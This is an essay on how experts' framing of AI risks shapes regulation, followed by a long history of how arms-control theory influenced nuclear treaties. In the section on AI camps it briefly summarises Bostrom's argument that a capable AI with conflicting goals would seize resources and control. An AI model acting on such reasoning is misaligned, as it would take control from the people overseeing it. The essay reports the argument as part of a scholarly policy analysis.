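# How experts' technical framing shapes which AI risks get regulated

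## Frames, expert communities and policy agendas

Expert framing is the way specialists describe, name and measure a danger, which influences what lawmakers do about it. In artificial intelligence (AI), these specialists include machine-learning researchers, lawyers and policy analysts, some of whom work for universities and some for the companies that build the systems. Lawmakers who adopt an expert's description of a danger usually also adopt a view of what causes it and who should deal with it. Political scientists and communication scholars have studied this process for decades, mostly in other fields such as nuclear power, pesticides and whaling, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

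Experts may describe the same general-purpose chatbot in ways that point to different regulation. A biosecurity specialist may describe it as a possible aid to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The problem is then dangerous knowledge inside the model and the rare malicious user who gets at it. The obvious remedy is to test the model before release and hold it back if it helps too much, and the obvious regulator is a body with links to the security services, since few other officials could judge the tests. A child psychologist may describe the chatbot as a product that harms lonely teenagers, because its design keeps them talking and the company profits when they do. The remedy might then be an age limit, a design change or compensation for a family, and a consumer-protection agency or a court would handle it. Both descriptions can be true, but a legislature that has heard only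 from the biosecurity specialist will probably not ask whether a chatbot that passes every test for weapons knowledge could still be bad for a fifteen-year-old.

American policy documents already differ in much this way. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful AI models. Both are meant to make AI safe, but the Blueprint addresses harms from ordinary use, such as discrimination, and recommends independent audits and narrow limits on data use. SB 1047 was meant to prevent incidents with mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could therefore count as safe under either document and unsafe under the other. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

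### Frames

Scholars call a description of this kind a "frame". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that they mostly used the word loosely, and proposed a definition. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable or memorable, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American news. Journalists using it picked out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four things. The two accounts of the chatbot mostly leave the moral judgement unspoken, but one implies that a terrorist is to blame and the other that a company is.

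Entman thought that what a frame leaves out might matter as much as what it includes. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes against it. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that version, 72 per cent of people chose the first programme. In the other version, the experimenters described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, and only 22 per cent chose it.

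The experiment isolates the effect of wording because the two versions are arithmetically the same. Competing descriptions in disputes over AI are seldom equivalent. The two accounts of the chatbot pick out different facts, and a reasonable person might think one set more serious. The result shows that description can change a choice, but not that differences in policy come from description. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers absorbed it, since they already have settled ideas.

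For the public policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein, a frame is the perspective from which people make sense of a messy, ill-defined situation and work out how to act on it. A frame in this sense lies deeper in the person than one in Entman's. Their book *Frame Reflection* (Basic Books, 1995) examined controversies such as abortion, welfare and environmental destruction, in which facts rarely persuade anyone, and argued that changing the frame can succeed where an appeal to the facts fails. The difference from Entman is useful in considering motive, because an expert who leaves something out of a description may be hiding it or may have learned in training not to see it.

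### How problems reach the agenda, and how some never do

Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems reach the point of official decision. Governments have to choose because, as Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, they face more problems than they have attention or resources for. Signé also notes that some ideas that reach an agenda never become policy. SB 1047, for example, reached the governor's desk but did not become law.

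Most scholars start from John Kingdon's 1984 account. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, present it as a theory for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon distinguished three streams: one in which people bring problems to officials' notice, one in which specialists work up solutions (often before anybody has asked for them), and one made up of elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood. When the streams occasionally meet, an advocate, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, can briefly attach a ready solution to a problem that officials have suddenly begun to care about. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 looks like such a moment, since Wang dates the turn of AI policy towards safety from it, and people who already had proposals were well placed to use it. Knaggård (2013), in *Framing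 the Problem*, noted that scholars had concentrated on the stream of solutions, and introduced the term knowledge broker for someone who works on the problem itself and gets officials to see it in a certain way. Scientific advisers often play this role.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for what became their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out a study of what happens to such definitions over decades. It covered eight American issues across the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, with civilian nuclear power as the leading case. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity too cheap to meter. Two decades and billions of dollars later, they thought it dangerous and somehow devious. In periods of enthusiasm, a small circle of companies and sympathetic officials can take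 over a policy and run it undisturbed for years. These arrangements look permanent, but they collapse when the public picture of the issue changes and opponents find another venue, meaning another committee, agency, court or level of government with authority to act. Officials in different venues may define the same issue differently at the same time, so an advocate who chooses how to describe a chatbot is partly choosing which officials will consider it.

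Baumgartner and Jones also held that every policy has rival images but that the public tends to focus on one at a time. Some issues, such as child abuse and drug abuse, have no respectable defenders, and the debate shifts from whether to act to how. AI risk is somewhat similar. Nobody defends bioterrorism or the neglect of teenagers, and experts mainly disagree about which deserves attention first and what to do about it.

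Some questions never reach open debate. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticised colleagues who looked for power only in officials' visible decisions. They defined nondecision-making as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. Entman describes a case that fits, though he does not use the term. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians argued over whether to fight at once or to try sanctions first and probably fight later. No prominent figure proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so reporters did not treat it as news, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

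It is less clear whether experts who narrow an agenda hold power. For Bachrach and Baratz, A has power over B only if the two want different things and B complies for fear of losing something B values more. They imagine an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he stops because he agrees, and the gun is irrelevant. A senator who accepts a biologist's account of a danger because it seems right is in the same position. Bachrach and Baratz would call this authority, which rests on reasoned agreement. They also warn researchers about the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see every one of them enacted without having any power over it. The same goes for an adviser whose every recommendation becomes law.

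### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how experts come by their authority over policy is Peter Haas's. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines. They have in common:

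- principled beliefs, which give them a reason rooted in values for acting;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which results;
- notions of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting evidence;
- a policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

Haas needed all four features to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups. Members of a profession share causal beliefs and a body of knowledge but no particular cause, while members of an interest group share a cause without an agreed body of knowledge. He also suggested that if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Observers can seldom apply this test in a live controversy,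 because each side disputes what counts as an anomaly.

The explanation of their influence starts from uncertainty. Officials are uncertain, in the sense Haas takes from the political scientist Alexander George, when they lack adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to foresee what each option would lead to. A state may not know its own interests, though many theories of international relations assume it does. On the ozone layer, one of Haas's cases, no minister could have worked out unaided what gases released on the ground would do several miles up, and so could not have known what the country ought to want. In a shock or crisis, leaders also cannot tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in office, and their departments' standing procedures may break down. So they turn to specialists, who can explain cause and effect, show how issues are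 connected, help a government identify its interests, and draft the policy. Governments may also want experts to back a decision they have already made, or to share the blame if it fails. Haas adds that experts whom politicians call in for these purposes sometimes end up steering policy towards goals of their own.

Haas argues that an expert community gains lasting influence when its members take posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Drawing on studies of organisations, he also argues that officials rarely reconsider an earlier choice until another crisis forces them to. An early definition of a problem can therefore remain in place after the uncertainty that allowed it to take hold has passed. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler follows this process among specialists in nuclear arms control.

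Haas accepted that the distribution of power, within and between countries, limits what experts can achieve, and he did not claim that they usually get their way. Earlier research had found that scientists had only a slight and short-lived influence on American regulation. He treated the knowledge a community shares as accepted belief, which may improve with time but is not necessarily correct. He also made an observation that matters especially for AI: when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, politicians tend to settle an issue more on its political merits than its technical ones.

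### The camps in the AI debate

AI has several such factions. One is the AI safety community, made up of researchers and funders concerned mainly with severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control over it. Wang traces the worry to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that machines might dominate people as they grew more capable. The best-known modern version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that a highly capable system will pursue goals over long periods without supervision and that, because resources and control help with almost any goal, a system whose goals conflict with human ones would have reason to seize both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the community's oldest organisations, wants governments to regulate AI development strictly and internationally, or to halt it. Other members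 work inside AI companies on methods of testing and supervising models. This community comes closest of any group in the debate to Haas's definition, because it has a value (preventing catastrophe), a causal explanation of the risk, technical standards of evidence and a policy project.

The AI ethics community studies discrimination, accountability and other harms of systems now in use. Many of its members gather under the label FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency. They work on biased algorithms, invasions of privacy, misinformation, the use of artists' work as training data without consent, and the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. The harms they describe often come from systems that are working as designed. Virginia Eubanks, for example, coined the phrase "digital poorhouse" for what automated social services do to the poor. Vice President Kamala Harris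 made a similar argument around the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when she asked whether the threat is not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Members of the community favour audits and legal rights, and some also favour refusal, which means declining to build a harmful system even when engineers could build it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a well-known organisation in this community, defends refusal.

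Legal experts are harder to classify. They include law professors, government drafters, and lawyers who work for regulators, companies and campaign groups. They know which duties a statute can impose, what a court or agency can check, and which existing category a new harm most resembles. By Haas's criteria they look more like a profession than an epistemic community, because they share training and standards of argument but not a view of how AI should develop, and a lawyer may draft for either of the research communities. Lawyers still influence how risks are defined. A lawyer who treats the chatbot as a defective product leads a legislature towards compensation, while treating it as a hazardous activity leads towards permits and inspections.

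A fourth group, the accelerationists, rejects most of this. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen held that more technology can solve any material problem and named stagnation and regulation as the real dangers. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare that manifesto with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. They argue that Andreessen's manifesto leads to deregulation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement to central control, and the Distributed AI Research Institute's philosophy to power for the communities that AI harms. They conclude that all three camps treat the future of AI as more or less fixed and so narrow the range of policies that anyone considers. The evidence for this is thin, with only one text for each camp, and the criticism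 fits the critics of present harms badly. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit that camp with informing the EU's AI Act, and they find that the Distributed AI Research Institute believes people can reshape or reject AI.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

A frame is hardest to replace once its term is in common use. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, gives the example of "affirmative action". Once such a term has caught on, a speaker who uses another one risks losing credibility or not being understood. "AI safety" has become such a term, and the camps disagree about what it covers.

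In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in designed systems and estimates and manages their risks, so work that uses other methods falls outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would probably endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but that people in the field often speak and act according to one of the others. As evidence they quote researchers such as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2021 defined the field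 as making machine learning more beneficial "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Such quotations show that the narrower usage is common among prominent people, but not how common it is in the field as a whole.

They defend the broad conception on two grounds. The first is that it better explains what holds the field together. Much work that everyone counts as AI safety, such as research on making models robust to hostile inputs, concerns present systems and has no special tie to catastrophe. Present and catastrophic harms are also continuous, since a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, namely the contents of its training text. The second ground is practical. A field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts politicians consult, so a narrow definition shuts out people who know how to reduce real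 harms. It also gives companies room to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

One objection is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not. Their reply is weaker than it looks because it compares a field that always ranks projects correctly by the harm they prevent with fields that do the same under an added restriction, and a restriction can never improve on a perfect ranking. Real funders and ministers make mistakes in ranking. They may well discount a danger that has no victims yet, and a community devoted to that danger could correct for the bias. The case for hearing both sorts of expert survives the objection because it requires only that each knows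 something the other does not.

Wang sees the ambiguity differently, calling AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the term to cover civil rights, disruption at work and biosecurity. A loose term helps to build a coalition, but it leaves the decision about what the regulator will look for until later, when the public argument may be over.

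### From definition to regulator

Experts can shape which AI risks get regulated at several stages, and their choices at each stage limit the next. They define the risk, for example as AI helping someone build a weapon or as AI harming a lonely teenager. They choose how to measure it. A capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a dangerous task, gives a result before the model is released, whereas harm to a teenager may take months to appear and may never have an agreed measure. They also match the risk to a legal form. A test result suits a duty on developers to assess models in advance, while a right to sue better serves an injured family. Some experts then join the bodies that apply the law, where they decide which risks to look for in the next model.

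## How arms control became the accepted way to think about nuclear weapons

Arms control means managing the number and type of weapons so that war becomes less likely, while disarmament means getting rid of them. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, proposed something close to disarmament. The United States would put all its production of atomic weapons under an international authority if other countries agreed not to make any. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements that left them with a total of about 4,000 long-range missile launchers and barred each from defending its whole territory against the other's missiles. President Richard Nixon told Congress that both countries were safer as a result.

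In the years between, a fairly small number of American strategists and scientists worked out a theory, now called strategic stability, that gave a rationale for such a bargain. Historians disagree about whether the theory led to the agreements or gave governments a respectable way to describe what they wanted to do anyway.

### Who gains by striking first

To illustrate the theory, suppose that two hostile countries, A and B, have 100 missiles each, with one warhead per missile. Both keep their missiles in the open in twenty groups of five, and a single warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a whole group. If A fires two warheads at each group, it uses 40 missiles, and on average only one of B's 100 survives. A still has 60, enough to destroy 60 cities, while B can destroy one in return. B would gain just as much by striking first.

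In a crisis, B's leaders have to guess the probability, p, that A will attack. If they wait, they can expect to lose 60p cities, and if they strike first they lose one. Striking first therefore loses fewer cities on average whenever p is above one in sixty, or a little under 2 per cent. A's leaders can do this sum too, and they know that B's leaders can. Each side's fear gives the other more to be afraid of, so a war could start that neither wanted.

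Now suppose that both countries put every missile in its own concrete silo, far from the next one, and that a warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside only three times in ten. If A fires all 100 missiles at B's silos, B has 70 left and A has none. B's leaders can therefore wait out a false alarm. Even if they expected A to ignore the silos and destroy 100 cities, they would lose 70 cities by striking first, so striking first would reduce their expected losses only if p were above 0.7. A has no reason to launch such an attack, because B would respond with all 100 missiles. Submarines that the enemy cannot find protect missiles even better than silos do.

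In this theory, missile defences are dangerous because they help an attacker more than a victim. Suppose B has 100 missiles and A builds a system that can shoot down 70. If B fires all its missiles at A's cities, 30 get through. If A strikes first and destroys 30 of B's missiles in their silos, B has only 70 left to fire back, and A can stop them all. In a crisis, B's leaders would know that their missiles were useful only if they fired early. In calmer times they would want more missiles, and A would then want a bigger defence. The argument is still used today. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that the missile defence now proposed for the United States is destabilizing.

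The standard statement of the theory is *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. According to Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), they called a situation stable if both sides had more reason not to start a war than to start one, and if shocks and alarms were unlikely to change that. Later writers divided the idea into crisis stability, which means little temptation to strike first when tension is high, and arms-race stability, which means little reason to keep building weapons. Schelling and Halperin wanted the two governments to agree on weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack. They suggested limiting missile accuracy and defences, and encouraged both sides to hide or protect their weapons. The aim was to keep each country vulnerable to destruction by the other, a condition critics later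 nicknamed MAD, for mutual assured destruction.

Silos offer little protection once a missile can carry several warheads, each with its own target. Engineers call these warheads MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. If every missile in the example carries ten, A can fire half its force, aim five warheads at each silo, and leave B with about 17 missiles against its own remaining 50. This is because each silo has a 0.7 chance of surviving one warhead, and 0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.17. The 17 missiles would still carry 170 warheads. People who otherwise accepted the theory disagreed about whether such an imbalance matters when the weaker side can still destroy all of the other side's large cities.

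### From a theory to a treaty

Adler (1992) makes the best-known case for the experts' influence in *The emergence of cooperation*, which applies the idea of an epistemic community to arms controllers and appeared in the special issue that Haas introduced. Because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, leaders could not learn from experience what such a war would be like or how to prevent it. Adler argues that they took their expectations from the experts' models instead. Critics of the experts agree. In a review for the US Naval Institute, quoted by Matias (2026) in *Strange Stability*, Commander Michael Axel says he thinks physicists had unusual influence because policymakers felt obliged to rely on forecasts about weapons that were hardly ever used.

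Adler traces the idea of arms control from the experts to the American government, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into a treaty. The idea began in several places at once. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. Physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories became government advisers. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, directed the staff of a study of civil and military defence and came to believe that no effort could protect the American people in a full nuclear war. In the autumn of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. A revised edition of 20,000 copies sold out the next year, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

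Adler describes the arms control community as a collection of factions united mainly by opposition to their rivals. Some of those rivals thought the United States should prepare to fight and win a nuclear war, and others wanted abolition or world government. Many scientists in the community had favoured disarmament themselves and agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. In Haas's terms, the community's members shared a policy project and an account of cause and effect, but not all their basic values. It seems that such a community can be influential without agreeing much on ultimate ends, but a coalition like this is also likely to put off the question of abolition indefinitely.

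The American government adopted the idea in stages. From 1958 the president's science adviser served with the secretaries of state and defence on the committee that set arms control policy. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, came to see the arms race as a cycle in which each side built weapons in response to the other's. Senior officers were harder to convince, and most found the theory "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. It seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and should perhaps leave its own cities undefended even if it learned how to defend them.

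Missile defence became a public quarrel at the end of the 1960s. The Soviet Union had paraded what looked like an anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, in 1964, and the Johnson administration planned an American system called Sentinel, with interceptors at fifteen sites in the continental United States and others in Hawaii and Alaska. Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. The change mattered because, under arms control theory, defending silos is stabilising. Like reinforcing them with concrete, it helps missiles survive for retaliation. Scientists still testified against Safeguard, partly because they doubted that it would work. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on such matters opposed it.

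Meanwhile American experts were explaining the theory to Soviet ones. They met at the Pugwash conferences, an international series for scientists worried about nuclear weapons, and from 1965 in a smaller group that continued for ten years. At the 1964 Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Soviet planners had shown no interest in such ideas at the start of the decade, according to RAND analysts of the time, but observers noticed a change after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each country accepted a limit of two defensive sites. A companion five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. Adler sees this sequence as evidence against structural realism, which explains what states do by the distribution of power among them. If he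 is right, the experts changed what governments wanted as well as advising them on how to get it.

### Other reasons for signing

Few of Nixon's reasons for signing came from Schelling. According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), Nixon wanted missile defence funded so that he could trade it for a halt to the Soviet build-up. Opposition to the Vietnam War had by then turned into a general revolt against military spending, and the Senate approved funds for the system in August 1969 by a single vote. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his promises of peace, and the White House sped up the missile talks because it needed a success. Nixon privately shared many of the hawkish critics' doubts about the result. According to Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, the pressure on Nixon came from people who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs.

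The Soviets had their own reasons for wanting a treaty. Cameron found that in 1967 a scientific committee concluded that a national missile defence was technically impossible, and the government cancelled the project. Once Soviet leaders believed they could not build such a system, a treaty that stopped the Americans from building one was an obvious gain. Soviet researchers had also begun to worry about the vulnerability of their silos. One of them, Yuri Mozzhorin, later recalled telling the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter an attack and keep the peace. This is nearly Schelling and Halperin's position. Mozzhorin may have absorbed it from Western writing, but if he worked it out from the vulnerability of the silos, the argument that the idea spread from the West is weaker. Adler himself lists other Soviet reasons, including the American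 lead in technology, the wish for recognised equality and the hope of saving money.

Fear of voters and a shortage of money explain why the two governments wanted some kind of agreement, but without the theory they would have found it very hard to present a promise to leave their own populations undefended as an achievement. Schelling told Congress in March 1969 that American officials thought differently about nuclear weapons partly because technology had forced them to and partly because they had spent ten years writing, negotiating and holding hearings about them.

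MIRVs are a harder test for Adler, because arms control theory conflicted with what the American government saw as its interests. The 1972 agreements did not limit them. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, was ahead, and continued. The administration cited the expected lead in warheads when it defended the agreements to conservatives. In theory, freezing the number of launchers even made matters worse, because it limited the number of targets while the number of warheads aimed at them grew. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" by counting weapons and ignoring accuracy, speed and warheads per target. The experts' ideas had prevailed on missile defence, where public opinion, cost and Soviet wishes supported them, but had failed on MIRVs, where following them would have meant giving up an American advantage.

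### Wilson's challenge

The historian Benjamin Wilson goes further in *Strange Stability* (2025), a book on the scientists who advised the American government. He argues that they meant to restrain the arms race but came to serve the armed forces and the weapons companies. In a Harvard interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he says American strategists were talking about protecting missiles and bombers for retaliation before they talked about strategic stability. The policy therefore came before the principle from which it is usually said to derive. Once the theory existed, strategists applied it flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to support policies they preferred for other reasons.

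Wohlstetter's early work for RAND is consistent with this, since it was about the vulnerability of American forces. An American officer does not need a theory of mutual restraint to want American bombers to survive an attack, but he does need one to want Soviet missiles to survive as well, and most generals found that second idea odd. Wilson's point about timing therefore weakens the claim that the theory led to hardened silos much more than the claim that it led to the ABM Treaty.

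Wilson also argues that the vocabulary was borrowed and could have been different. Deterrence was a term from criminology, where it meant preventing crime by the prospect of punishment. Senator Brien McMahon, a former head of the Justice Department's criminal division, brought it into the nuclear debate in 1951. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, also a lawyer, compared the threat of nuclear retaliation to a community's precautions against burglars. Wilson sees stability, too, as a metaphor from outside the study of strategy, and an author's note, Labocine's *Benjamin Wilson*, gives its sources as economics and cybernetics. The arithmetic about missile silos would be the same under any name, but the choice of metaphor affected who seemed to be at fault. Dulles's burglar is plainly the Soviet Union, whereas the two sides in Schelling and Halperin's theory are interchangeable, so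 an American missile can be as much of a problem as a Soviet one.

Wilson's most serious charge is that arms controllers put great effort into showing that disarmament was utopian, because nobody could verify it, and dangerous, because nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb. The second claim follows from their theory. If both countries have 70 missiles that would survive an attack, one that secretly builds ten more gains nothing, but if both have none, the first to build ten can threaten the other without fear of retaliation. Wilson remarks that the argument was very convenient for the military research organisations to which the arms controllers were attached.

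The argument that countries could rearm after disarming was convenient, but it may still be right. Its strength depends on how fast a country could rearm, how soon others would notice, and whether that risk is worse than keeping thousands of warheads forever and relying on nobody to make a mistake. Few officials seriously compared the two risks. In March 1969 Schelling contrasted the realistic negotiations then in prospect with "all the fantasy and pretense" about general disarmament a few years earlier. He had some grounds for saying this, since the journalist Saville Davis had described how Washington habitually professed disarmament to please the public while the people in charge did not want it. Cameron notes that in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 the nuclear powers promised only to pursue measures towards disarmament, not to conclude any. This comes close to what Bachrach and Baratz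 called nondecision-making, because abolition remained an official aim but hardly anyone in office treated it as an option.

### The quarrel over Bethe and Garwin

Wilson calls his subjects "R&D elites", people who had a stake in research and development and always recommended more of it. In a favourable review, Matias, who is not a historian, picks out Wilson's phrase "development without deployment". Advisers could please the peace movement by opposing a weapon's deployment, and please the laboratories and contractors by supporting further research on it. According to a trade review of *Strange Stability* in Publishers Weekly, the book shows that these scientists had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. Wilson's own position is milder, at least in the Harvard interview, where he says the scientists served forces they claimed to oppose, sometimes without realising it.

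The argument turned to individual scientists in January 2026, when Wilson published an article about Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had attacked missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. According to Matias's account of the book, they held contracts with weapons makers at the time, and they first submitted a draft that supported the system, then changed it under firm guidance from the editors. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* page *Hans Bethe* lists four replies, including one by Garwin's son and one by the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both men.

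The nuclear historian Barton Bernstein (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Responsibility in scholarship*, for which he checked several of Wilson's documents. The president's science advisers wrote in 1960 that there "may be valid arguments" for one missile defence programme, but Wilson reported them as saying that valid arguments existed. Wilson also quoted a 1965 advisory report and left out its warning that deployment might be to the "long-term net disadvantage" of the United States. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard, and disclosed in the letter that he had helped to develop its concepts. Bernstein doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. Bethe's papers, on which much of the case depends, are now closed on national security grounds.

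These objections seriously weaken the claim that the two men hid their work and misled the public, and they make a financial motive look doubtful, especially for Garwin. They do less to weaken the claim about development without deployment. Bernstein accepts that the 1965 panel recommended further design and research, and suggests that this was an uneasy compromise in which members who disliked missile defence gave its supporters only part of what they wanted. If so, the motive was better than Wilson supposes, but the research was still funded.

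Defenders of the scientists can point to cases where scientists seem to have changed policy. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, argues that some changed it for the better, and three physicists give a first-hand account of work in the 1980s and 1990s in Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). The most striking example is the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov. When he returned from internal exile, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was refusing deep cuts in missiles unless President Ronald Reagan kept his planned space-based defence within the ABM Treaty. Sakharov argued publicly that the American system would never be very effective and that Gorbachev should accept the cuts. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later. Sakharov may have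 hastened the change, but Gorbachev had been softening his position since September 1985 and did not drop the condition for long-range missiles until 1989.

### Two meanings of stability

By the 1980s the theory's vocabulary was so well established that both superpowers used it against each other in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which began in 1982 and led to a treaty in 1991. The treaty's preamble commits both countries to strategic stability, and Cameron argues that the treaty was mostly a victory for the American meaning of that term.

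The disagreement came from how each country had built its forces. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos. The United States had 24 per cent on land and half at sea, where they were much harder to find. American officials defined the danger as large land-based missiles with many warheads, which could destroy silos but were themselves easy to destroy, so their owner would be tempted to use them before losing them. Soviet officials defined it as anything that might leave them unable to retaliate, including accurate American submarine missiles, cruise missiles (small, low-flying guided weapons) and above all defences in space. The American definition was a sound inference from the theory and the Soviet one was closer to Schelling and Halperin's, but each described weapons that the other country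 had or was developing.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I treaty, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of cuts in missiles | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Stricter limits than on other weapons | No special limits | Soviet force cut from 308 to 154 |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban above a range of 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
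| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban above a range of 600 km | High limits outside the main treaty, without checks |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with limits on movement |

The counting rules let each side deploy more warheads than the nominal limit of 6,000. A B-52 bomber could carry 20 cruise missiles but counted as carrying ten. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that the United States would be able to deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

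Private remarks by American officials suggest that stability was not their main concern. They objected to Soviet mobile missiles partly because the United States could not target them, although arms control theory considered this the most desirable quality in a missile. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." When Reagan announced his plan for space defences in 1983, he said they would bring "a truly lasting stability", though mainstream arms control theorists thought such defences highly destabilising.

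The ideas may have had more effect on the Soviet side. Some experts in the foreign ministry supported the cuts because they thought a force concentrated in silos was vulnerable and therefore dangerous, much as a reader of Schelling would. Gorbachev cared less about this. He thought small advantages meant nothing while each country could still destroy the other, and he needed relief from military spending and, by 1991, Western money. The language of stability let him present a lopsided treaty as one between equals.

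In Cameron's view, the theory in START mostly justified a policy that came from elsewhere. But justification can still affect what gets built. Reagan did not mention stability when he first proposed the talks in November 1981. He began to in May 1982, when a mass movement for a freeze on new nuclear weapons was threatening his plans and his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted a proposal that would put him "on the side of the Angels". That December the House of Representatives refused to fund production of the MX, a new missile that could carry up to twelve accurate warheads. Four months later a presidential commission again recommended the MX, along with a small mobile missile and arms reductions, and argued that the package would make the nuclear balance more stable. Congress then approved a reduced version.

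## What nuclear experts' language and calculations left out

Experts who reasoned in terms of strategic stability could compare missiles, silos and warheads with some precision. They had much less to say about burned people, radioactive fallout, or whether any country should own such weapons. Experts can leave a question out in three ways. Their vocabulary may have no word for it, so anyone who raises it sounds naive. Their calculations may not assign a number to an effect, which then counts as zero. The people who would raise the question may also be left out of the discussion. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a committee can hear from a Hiroshima survivor and still use the same formula.

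### A year among the defence analysts

In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between government, universities and think tanks and worked out the theory behind American nuclear policy. Cohn then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, talking with analysts and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes what she heard and how the year changed her own thinking. She called the analysts' language "technostrategic" because she thought its habits of reasoning, such as game theory and mathematical modelling, came from technology itself.

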